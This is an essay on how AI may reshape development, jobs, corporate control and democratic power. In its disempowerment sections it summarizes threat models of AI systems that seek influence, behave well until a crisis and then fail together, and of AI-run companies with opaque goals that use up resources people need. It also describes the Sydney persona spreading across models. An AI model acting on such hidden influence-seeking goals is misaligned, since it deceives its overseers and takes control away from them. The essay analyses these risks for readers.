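Most poor countries have little oil and no chip industry, but their people can still gain by using AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends "small AI", meaning cheap, task-specific tools that work by text message or on a basic phone. Such tools already speed up medical screening, give farmers better weather forecasts and help teachers plan lessons. The report's advice also covers the courts, according to Kulkarni's article *World Bank* (2026) for the Indian news site Rediff.

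These gains could be larger in poor countries than in rich ones. Someone in London who asks an AI about a rash may avoid a week's wait for a doctor, while someone in a village without a clinic may get the only diagnosis available. But the villager still needs a pharmacy that stocks the medicine, and legal advice does little good if the local court takes ten years to hear a case.

Leapfrogging means skipping a stage that richer countries went through, as people did when they bought mobile phones without having had a landline. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) makes the boldest claim for leapfrogging with AI, that developing countries could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century if governments quickly close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. That condition is very hard to meet, because closing those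 gaps has always been a large part of development.

Open-weight models make leapfrogging more plausible than it looked in 2021. Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to widen the gap in knowledge between countries, because private companies held so much of the expertise and data. Now anyone with the hardware can download a model that is months behind the best ones. A clothing company in Ethiopia could ask it how to run a production line, which used to take foreign managers or years of trial and error to learn. The old way for poor countries to catch up was to combine imported know-how with underused labor. AI makes the know-how much cheaper, but it also lowers the value of the labor.

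The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, less than a third of the rate in rich countries. EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026) also reports the Bank's estimate that AI could make people meaningfully more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies. These figures look encouraging for now, but generative AI can't sew or harvest, so low exposure today is weak evidence of how these countries would fare if robots could do that work. A count of jobs at risk may also miss people whose foreign customers automate and stop buying from them.

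A UN panel, however, warned in July that the rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

Figures on AI use give the pessimists some support. Microsoft tracks generative AI use in 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that 28.8 percent of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2 percent in the "Global South", and that the gap had widened. About 23 percent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, and the World Bank found a wider gap for advanced uses.

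Poor countries can be catching up even while the gap in percentage points grows. If use rose from 10 to 16 percent in poor countries and from 20 to 28 percent in rich ones, the gap would widen even though use was growing proportionally faster in poor countries. This may be why OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) can describe ChatGPT's users as increasingly global. The larger obstacle is that about 2 billion people are still offline (Bika, 2026, *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*). Some 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no internet access.

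A country can use AI heavily without owning it. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have the highest rates of use in Microsoft's ranking, at over 70 and 64 percent. The United States, home of the companies that make the leading models, ranks 21st with 33 percent.

### What is happening to call centers

Like clothing factories, call centers gave people in poorer countries a way to sell their labor to richer ones, and AI can now do a good part of call center work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that the number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. The decline began in rich countries.

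In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing. A general slump in office work would have affected both, so AI is a plausible cause, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Most workers in these countries who changed jobs didn't move up. Only 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get more out of a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Revelio Labs also cites an International Labour Organization warning that the most exposed jobs in poorer countries, though few, are often how women and young people get into steady work.

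Employment in the Philippines seems to contradict all this. The country's contact center and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, the economist JC Punongbayan writes in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). Both sets of figures could be right, because the Philippine total includes back-office work as well as calls, and a country with low costs and experienced workers can gain business even while the world market shrinks. Punongbayan adds that hiring might have been even stronger without AI.

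The wider Philippine outsourcing industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. The old target required growth of 9.6 percent a year, while the new one requires about 4 percent, close to the 3.7 percent the industry reported for 2025, so the cut is weak evidence of a collapse in confidence.

Whether the jobs last depends partly on how much more customer service companies buy as it gets cheaper. In one study that Punongbayan cites, AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. If the number of problems stayed the same, companies would need 13 percent fewer workers. To keep everyone employed, demand would have to rise by 15 percent.

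AI could bring in some of that demand by removing language barriers. Fortune (2026) reports that an early feature for translating eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent, and the economist Emma Harrington thinks something similar may now be happening with labor. With live translation, a worker in Manila could help a customer in Osaka. This works only while the AI can translate the conversation but can't handle it alone.

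American politics may hurt Philippine call centers sooner than AI does. Congress is considering the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America bill, and the US Federal Communications Commission has proposed measures to bring call center work back to the country. Punongbayan thinks clients may delay expanding in the Philippines before any new rule takes effect. If they do, a hiring slowdown there would be hard to attribute to AI.

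## How competition moves decisions from people to machines

Most shareholders already leave a company's decisions to its managers, but they can usually follow what the managers are doing and replace them. If AI managed the company, owners could lose both of these abilities, even if the AI obeyed every instruction. Competition alone might cause this.

### One company's decisions

Suppose a company sells spare car parts, and its AI makes 1,000 decisions each working day about prices, orders and suppliers. At first, people approve every one. Each review takes three minutes, so reviewing a week's decisions takes 250 hours, and the company needs seven full-time reviewers.

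Human review of an AI's decisions saves money only if the AI makes enough mistakes. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends three minutes on each decision, so each review costs $3. Suppose also that the average mistake costs $100 and reviewers catch four in five. If the AI gets 10 percent of its decisions wrong, a review saves $8 on average, but if it gets 1 percent wrong, a review saves only 80 cents, which is less than it costs. A rival that stops reviewing can then charge less, and it can change its prices in seconds.

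A company keeps one manager, who checks one in fifty of the AI's decisions and finds about one mistake a week. Later she decides her time is better spent giving the AI targets, such as a 6 percent profit margin without losing more than 2 percent of customers. Eventually the AI suggests the targets too, because it forecasts better than she does. She can refuse them, but profits have been lower in the years she did.

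| Stage | What people do | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Approve every decision | 250 |
| Sampling | Check one decision in fifty | 5 |
| Targets | Set goals and read a report | 2 |
| Suggested targets | Approve the AI's goals | ½ |

In this example, the AI never disobeys, and the company may be one of hundreds. Each step makes sense for the business. But when people approved every order, they once kept buying from a small supplier through a bad season because it would otherwise have closed. No target covers that kind of decision, and the manager may not think to add one until the supplier has closed.

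The example holds only if the AI does nearly as well without the manager as with her. If the two together made much better decisions than the AI alone, competition would favor companies that kept her. A person and an AI together still do much better than the AI alone in much office work. In Epoch AI's October test, a manager would have rejected or sent back the AI's work on every task.

For competition to push owners into giving up control, human review also has to be expensive enough to slow their growth substantially. Suppose every owner earns the same return and most reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one careful owner spends 4 percent on human oversight and reinvests 95 percent. By the time the economy has grown a hundredfold, the careful owner's share of it has shrunk by only about 17 percent, which would hardly force anyone to give up control.

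Human oversight hurts a company far more when customers can switch within days or when delay makes a decision worthless. A stock trader can't wait three minutes for approval, but a company choosing where to build a factory can wait a month. People could therefore keep making the large, slow decisions for longer, although a manager might be choosing from a list of sites the AI drew up.

### Goals that are easy to measure

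AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a whole society could end up in the manager's position. Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. The same method can't help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly measure whether he chose well.

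Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach, so Christiano expects them to crowd out goals that are hard to measure. A police force might reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. A company might raise its profits by manipulating its customers. For a while, people would notice these problems and choose better measures. As the system became more complicated, they would need AI to help fix the measures too, and that AI would also be pursuing a measurable goal.

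People might never all agree that things had gone wrong. They would be getting richer for a while, and well-informed people could honestly disagree about whether AI was serving them any worse than corporate lobbyists or corrupt officials had. A country that slowed its adoption of AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of Christiano's essay describes a danger that does require disobedient AI. Training favors systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence will score well because good behavior is the best way to gain more influence. Many such systems might behave well until a war or cyberattack made recovery impossible, then fail together. Even the first half of the essay assumes that people have partly failed to make AI try to do what its users want. The spare-parts company example doesn't assume this failure, since the company's AI does try to do what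 its users want.

In the comments on his essay, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would make AI loyal enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman replied that a gradual decline would not last long either way. He argued that people with fairly loyal AI would immediately use it to build more loyal AI and to undo things like news feeds that manipulate them into clicking, and that if they had lost the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly everything else.

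Loyal AI advisers could represent people better than people now represent themselves. Hardly anyone reads the contracts they sign or the bills their representatives vote on, and an AI could read all of them and point out the tricks. That would address much of what Christiano describes.

An adviser is less help when the problem is what everyone else is doing. Suppose two rival companies each earn $10 million a year if both review their AI's decisions and $9 million if neither does. If only one reviews, it earns $6 million and its rival earns $12 million. An honest adviser will tell each company that it earns more by dropping review, whatever the other does. If both follow the advice, each earns $9 million instead of $10 million.

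The advisers could also explain the trap and draft an agreement to escape it, and superhuman ones might be very good at finding terms and catching cheats. Competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back, so a legislature might have to impose the terms. Spreading AI widely protects people against a single dominant owner, but it makes an agreement harder to reach, because five companies can agree far more easily than five thousand.

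### Different routes to the same result

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) introduced the term RAAP for a process that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Persuading one member not to go can be harder than persuading the whole group to go somewhere else.

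Critch thinks competition to produce could work the same way. In his story, companies adopt software that first advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because they close deals faster, and firms in materials, construction and power eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The workers retire on generous terms, and people enjoy plentiful cheap goods. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely keeping it quiet. In the end, the machines use up or destroy things that only people need, such as farmland and drinking water.

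Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate along with their customers instead of being left behind. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom until the stricter countries relax theirs too. Critch concludes that making each AI system safe may not be enough, and that people should also look for ways to reduce the competitive pressure.

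The ending of Critch's scenario is its least convincing part. If shareholders were running out of drinking water, a loyal AI would spend the company's money on water. Critch avoids this by supposing that the companies' real objectives are opaque and left over from early training, which means his AI isn't fully loyal. Competition alone can explain why boards stop understanding their companies, but not why the companies would let their owners die.

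Reversing course could be very hard well before that point. In one version, people ask for the production web to be shut down, but governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Christiano made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that by then "almost all of the people doing anything in the world" would oppose going back, and that most of those "people" would be AIs.

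### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. It starts by observing that all three mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly by explicit choice, when they vote, strike, boycott a company or decide what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't run without them.

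A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and most of GDP goes to pay for work, so people are on both sides of most transactions. If AI did the work and also chose the suppliers and products, the economy could keep growing while responding less and less to what people wanted.

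Culture has also always depended on people to spread ideas, so beliefs that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI can write, select and pass on ideas by itself, which weakens that limit. States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think it's easy to underestimate how much this dependence protects people, because nobody has seen an economy, a culture or a state run without them.

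Institutions can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies, but they can also influence one another in ways that harm people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that grow rich from AI could do the same, and then use friendlier laws to grow richer.

Even a sensible remedy can move the problem from one area to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend less on employers and more on the government, while the government comes to need them less. Losing influence in one area can therefore speed up losses in others.

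People may also stop training for jobs before AI can do them. If students expect AI to take over accounting within ten years, fewer will study it, and firms will train fewer juniors. By the time the AI is ready, hardly anyone will be left who could do the work or check it. The spare-parts company could have the same problem if its AI started making strange decisions after five years, because the former reviewers would have moved on.

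Kulveit and colleagues consider a mild outcome in which people grow richer but make fewer and fewer decisions. They also consider a severe one in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live, and humanity might die out. The severe outcome is much less likely, because wages, income from capital and government transfers would all have to fail at once, even though a small part of the economy's output would be enough to support everyone.

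The claim that being needed protects people is also doubtful. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved and treated them terribly, while most pensioners live decently although few employers need them. Being needed is at best one protection among several. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even the worst regimes in history depended on people, so their subjects had some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs fell. A fully automated regime would not depend on people in this way.

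80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, calls the problem potentially very important in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, but is very uncertain how likely it is. Its reasons for doubt include that AI might help people solve the problem and that a society run by benevolent AI might be a very good place to live. Handing over decisions becomes dangerous when nobody can take them back, so whether such a society would be good depends largely on whether people could change their minds. Someone who hires a gardener, for example, no longer decides how to trim the hedge but can still fire the gardener.

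### Rules that require a person

Owners, voters and regulators could insist that people keep reviewing important decisions. Such rules can survive fierce competition. Large passenger planes fly with two pilots, even though airlines would save money with one, because regulators require it of every airline. A large market could require human review from every company that sells there, wherever it is based. That would weaken the race between countries in Critch's story, since a company could not avoid the rule by moving abroad.

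Rules of this kind are harder to maintain where no authority governs all the rivals, as with armies. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more a rule costs, the harder companies will try to get around it. They worry that if only some countries adopt such rules, the strongest economies could be those where people have the least say. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

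A company can also obey a rule requiring human approval without anyone really deciding anything. A reviewer with 500 decisions to approve in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. For the rule to have much effect, it would have to give reviewers enough time and protect them when they say no. That would bring back most of the cost companies wanted to avoid, so a rule covering a few important decisions is more likely to last than one covering everything.

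### What gets copied

Competition could also change what the AI systems are like. Suppose two kinds of AI worker are equally able, but one spends a tenth of its time on something that earns nothing, such as composing music for its own enjoyment. Each week, their owners divide the computers between the two kinds in proportion to what each earned. If the two kinds start equal in number, the musical kind makes up 0.4 percent of the AI workers after a year. The same selection among people, with 25 years to a generation, would take 1,300 years.

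Nick Bostrom has worried about this since 2002. Kulveit and colleagues cite his warning that evolution could wear away even humanity's core values. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines competition eliminating consciousness if conscious minds turned out to be less efficient. The result would be a "Disneyland with no children", a civilization full of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them. Robin Hanson describes an economy of human minds copied into computers, in which competition leaves mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Dan Hendrycks argues that evolution will generally favor selfish AIs.

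The traits that competition favors in AI depend on who is paying. As long as the customers are people, competition should favor AI that people like and trust, much as dog breeders have favored friendly dogs. That protection weakens as AI systems come to buy mainly from each other. Owners can copy a model exactly, so a trait they value need not be lost by accident. The danger is that they would give it up deliberately, through a series of small savings, to keep up with rivals that had already done so.

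A pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily, without anyone having chosen it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even models from other companies would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies learned to suppress it.

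### How much people delegate in 2026

Some of the best figures on delegation come from Anthropic, which has reached roughly the third stage of the spare-parts example in its engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the share at 90 percent in October, when Anthropic published its filing for a stock market listing.

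Research is also shifting from people to machines. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company that month.

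People still choose most of the goals. In one experiment, Anthropic had AI agents study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's results and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

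Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done. Its best model suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because the test included only moments when they had gone wrong, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions.

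The division of labor looks similar outside the company. Anthropic reports that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. Decisions may move to machines more slowly in jobs where results are harder to test than code.

Much less is known about how carefully people check the results. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If someone used to spend an hour a day reading new code, reading eight times as much at the same pace would take the whole working day. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change as well. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about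 a third of the bugs that engineers missed and that later caused failures of its website. Handing over some of the checking can therefore make the work safer.

Anthropic's staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. Claude may be making fewer mistakes, or people may be checking less closely. The company's measure of success can't distinguish between the two, because it counts sessions that needed no corrections, and people don't correct mistakes they overlook. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A company could test how well its people check the AI's work by planting errors in it and counting how many they catch.

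## Political power when states need less human work

Governments, like companies, could need fewer people. A modern state taxes workers' pay, recruits soldiers and police from the population, and loses money when people strike or riot. The people who supply its money and soldiers can ask for schools, pensions or the vote in return. If machines did the work and the fighting, people would have less to bargain with. This could happen in many countries at once, even if none dominated the rest.

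### Why elites gave up power

Britain extended the vote to more men in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the rich paid a growing share. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the ruling elite agreed to a change that would cost it so much because it feared a revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the first reform, said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and riots broke out in London's Hyde Park a year before the second.

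The elite could have offered money instead of votes, but the poor had little reason to trust such an offer, because the elite could stop paying once the crowds went home. With the vote, the poor could keep taxing the rich for as long as they liked.

Suppose the average income is $100 a year, but the poorest 80 percent of people earn only $40 each. If they could vote, they would tax all income at 30 percent and share the money equally among everyone, which would give them $58 each. If they revolted, they would take over the whole economy but destroy 60 percent of it, leaving them with $50 each. They would therefore prefer the vote to a revolt, and a revolt to staying at $40.

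The elite might instead offer the same tax and payments only in years when a revolt is possible. If a revolt is possible one year in five, the offer is worth about as much as a steady $45 a year under Acemoglu and Robinson's formulas (counting a dollar next year as 90 cents today). The poor would do better by revolting, so the elite has to give them the vote. If a revolt is possible four years in five, the offer is worth about $55 a year, and the elite can keep power by paying.

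A well-organized working class may therefore get welfare without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party. The country's rulers created a welfare state in the 19th century but kept control of the government until 1918, when military defeat brought Germany close to revolution.

The vote may also have spread because elites came to believe in equality, rival factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three mattered, especially for women's votes, but see the threat of revolution as the main reason poor men got the vote. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, a later paper they wrote with colleagues including Naidu, found that democracy doesn't consistently reduce inequality, so the vote may be worth less to the poor than the example suggests.

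### How automation could undo the bargain

Ben Garfinkel's 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* applies this theory to AI. In farming societies, rich landowners had good reason to fear that voters would divide up their land. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also gained from educated workers, so they had less reason to oppose public schools. Refusing reform was also riskier for industrialists, because workers in cities could gather quickly, armies relied on conscripts, and trouble at one supplier could stop production at many factories.

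Automation would reverse most of the conditions that favor democracy. Strikes and draft resistance would no longer hurt anyone, and machines might be able to break up protests. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because a large class living on welfare might demand radical redistribution, and educating that class would no longer make elites richer. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialization and automation where conditions happen to suit democracy.

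He expects democracy to recede within the next several centuries, partly because dictatorship was the normal form of government for most of the past 5,000 years. One reader objected that he gave no figures on how often trends that have lasted two centuries reverse. That is a fair objection to the historical half of his argument, but the economic half matters more for the next few decades.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people get concessions because they can overthrow the government, whether or not they have jobs. If automated police and soldiers made every revolt fail, the elite would not need to offer votes or money. But people who had lost their jobs would keep much of their leverage as long as the state relied on human soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Since AI is advancing faster in office work than in robotics, mass unemployment could come well before automated armies.

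Police forces have already automated part of their work. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research finding that Chinese local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest. People still have to make the arrests, so these governments continue to depend on police officers who follow orders.

### The intelligence curse

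Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money and can threaten an organization's hold on power. The intelligence curse is the hypothesis that rulers and firms that earn from AI instead of from people will lose their reason to invest in people.

Suppose a state spends $120,000 on a girl's education, which raises her pay by $20,000 a year for 40 years. If the state taxes the extra pay at 30 percent, it gets back $240,000, twice what it spent. If AI reduced the gain in pay to $5,000 a year, the state would get back only $60,000. Her parents might still want the schooling and vote for it, but the finance ministry would count it as a loss.

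This can happen without a single dominant owner, since a hundred AI companies could each find that training local workers no longer pays, and a hundred governments could find the same about their citizens. Carvalho also argues that democratic institutions could break down no matter how concentrated the AI industry is, although he presents this as an unlikely worst case.

He adds that rich families might become hard to tax if they stopped buying and selling. A family that owns a car factory pays taxes on its profits, its workers' wages and the things it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, the government would have few transactions left to tax. The government could tax the land and the robots instead, but it would have to find the robots and estimate their value.

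Competition between states could add to the pressure. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI to give its citizens an income might fall behind its rivals. They support this with a theory by MacInnes and colleagues that states can keep only the social arrangements that let them survive against other states. For example, small groups of warriors in chariots dominated the battlefield and held power because bronze was scarce. Power spread more widely once there was enough iron to arm large numbers of ordinary men.

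The more a country spends on supporting its citizens, the further it would fall behind a rival that spends nothing on its own. Suppose the two economies start at the same size, and the rival invests everything it can and grows by 10 percent a year. If supporting citizens used up half of the first country's money for investment and halved its growth to 5 percent, its economy would be 61 percent smaller than its rival's after 20 years. If it used up only a twentieth, growth would be 9.5 percent and the gap would be 9 percent. Full automation could make countries so rich that decent support for everyone was cheap, so the pressure to cut it may be weaker than Drago and Laine suggest. That pressure would still matter in an arms race where a small lead could decide a war.

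### What oil did to governments

Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from countries that depend on oil and minerals. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the oil curse theory as "no taxation, no representation". A ruler who can fund the government with oil revenue doesn't have to tax citizens, so they get less say in how the country is governed.

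The best-known study against this theory is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier researchers had mostly compared countries with oil to countries without it, but an oil-rich dictatorship might have been a dictatorship even without oil. Haber and Menaldo instead compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil blocks democracy. Many versions of their analysis even suggested a "resource blessing", according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

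Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The political scientist Ranjit Lall reached the same conclusion using a different method of filling gaps in the data.

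*More Oil, Less Democracy* (Tsui, 2011) estimates that discovering 100 billion barrels of oil, about as much as Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tracks 36 countries whose production had peaked. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, and pro-democracy protests became more common. Other changes in the same years could explain these results, but the theory predicts this pattern.

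People in oil countries did not generally become worse off as they lost political power. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013), Smith finds that major resource discoveries since 1950 raised income per person and education levels and reduced infant mortality, but weakened democratic institutions. These findings count against Drago and Laine's prediction that states will stop investing in people, but support their worry that people will lose political power.

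Living conditions vary widely between oil states. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, 109 infants per thousand still died in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty.

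Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* attributes Oman's generous welfare provision to the subversive movements that threatened its rulers in the 1960s and 1970s. The rulers used welfare to win people over. As in 19th-century Germany, people who could threaten the government got benefits without gaining control of it. Automated police could make such threats much less frightening to rulers, so an AI-funded autocracy might have less reason to provide similar benefits.

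Norwegians got both the benefits of their country's oil wealth and control over it. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, and by the time it discovered oil it had honest officials, reliable courts and a press that watched the government closely. Voters could therefore decide from the start how to use the money, and the country's oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. In countries with weak institutions, whoever held power could take the money.

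*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) shows that Norway's experience was not just luck. It compares each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no oil shock. Oil made most of the 12 less democratic in the long run, but it did no harm to those that were already strongly democratic. This is probably the most encouraging evidence for today's democracies. However, the sample is small, and Norway has always relied on its citizens' work, with oil providing only about 30 percent of government revenue.

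### How AI income differs from oil income

A government can take over an oil field and sell the oil itself, but AI income might be spread over thousands of companies, so the government would have to collect it through taxes. The companies could hide profits, threaten to move abroad or ask for favors in return for paying. Carvalho expects them to gain considerable influence over what the government funds.

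The government would still have to bargain, but with the owners of capital instead of workers. This would protect most citizens if most of them owned a good number of shares, but if a few thousand families owned nearly everything, it would mainly protect those families.

Andersen and Ross's finding is somewhat encouraging, because oil did no visible harm to democracy when private companies kept most of the profits. But governments in those years still had to tax their own people. If wages collapsed, governments would have much less to tax.

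Like oil fields, data centers and chip factories are large, few in number and hard to hide, so a state could tax them heavily or seize them even if thousands of companies shared the computers inside. AI could also make rulers even less dependent on the population than oil has. Oil states still need soldiers and officials, whose jobs AI could do. They also have some reason to train people for other work because the oil may run out, while AI would not.

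Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, while oil provided about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If the corporate tax share in those democracies rose toward the Saudi figure, their governments would be losing one of their main reasons to care whether people can earn a living.

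### Supporting people whose work nobody needs

Rich countries support pensioners without needing their work, but pensioners can protect themselves by voting. Severely disabled people can't strike and are too few to win elections alone, yet rich countries support them too. Trammell and Ho explain how such support could continue even if everyone who paid for it was selfish. A rich man pays his taxes because the courts would punish him if he didn't. Other taxpayers fund the courts because they too would be punished for not paying. Nobody in this arrangement needs the work of the people who receive the money.

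Such an arrangement could last indefinitely, but only while the payers expect one another to keep paying. Trammell and Ho accept that a shock, or a new agreement among the wealthy, could end it. Taxpayers today also have a selfish reason to support pensions and disability benefits, since they expect to grow old and may become disabled, whereas the owner of a thousand robot factories would not expect to need a basic income.

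Automated force makes this arrangement riskier for the people who depend on it. If the owners all agreed to stop paying, their machines could protect their property from everyone else. But if only one owner stopped paying, that owner would face the machines of a government and of other owners who still supported the system. It would therefore be harder for many separate owners to abandon everyone else than for a single dominant owner, unless most of them wanted to.

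### Keeping the vote

People without jobs could still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, includes the argument that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. If most people lost their jobs, they would have a large majority and a strong reason to use it. Rights often survive long after the conditions that produced them, because parties, courts and officials organize around those rights.

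Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that an elite can't take the vote back, because it is difficult to exclude people once parties have formed. But France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and a coup followed in 1851. French democracy was only two years old in 1850, and an old democracy would probably be harder to dismantle, as the oil studies also suggest.

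Even in an old democracy, somebody has to enforce election results. A president who refused to leave office would need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many might say no. Automated soldiers might obey whoever controlled their instructions. A country could reduce this danger by requiring several independent bodies, such as the courts and the legislature, to approve any use of automated force at home. It would have to establish this requirement while it still had human soldiers, because afterwards a person with sole control of the machines could refuse to give up any of that control.

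Elections could also continue while voters lost influence over the outcome. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority approval and can use AI to change people's opinions cheaply. An evenly divided public suits the elite, which can then change the result by persuading very few people. If 49 out of 100 voters support a policy, the elite has to persuade only two more to create a majority, compared with 31 more if only 20 support it. As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite therefore pushes the public toward an even split faster.

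Competition between two elites can instead make voters less divided. The elite in power may try to unite voters behind its own position so that a rival would have to change many minds to win. Having several powerful groups might therefore reduce political division, but voters would not be in charge if one of those groups had created the agreement. Nobody has yet shown that AI persuasion works this well in real elections.

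### Ways to strike without a job

People might also be able to withhold something other than work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of universal basic capital in which each citizen would get a unique key to a portion of the country's compute that only they could use or rent out. Trammell and Ho discuss a more extreme version, in which people own valuable machines that they can shut down or even destroy.

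Suppose citizens' keys control half of a country's compute. If a fifth of the citizens withheld their share, the country would lose 10 percent of its compute, which could do as much damage as a large strike. But if total compute doubled every year and none of the new chips needed a key, the keys would control only 3 percent after four years. People who lived on the rent from their compute would also struggle to withhold it for long, just as strikers run out of savings.

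Keys alone would not stop a government with automated police from seizing the data centers and replacing the locks. The locks would have to be built into the hardware so that tampering with them made the chips useless. Switches that destroy important machines would be harder for a government to ignore, but Trammell and Ho warn that badly designed switches would carry immense risks. A hacker or a small group of extremists could also use them.

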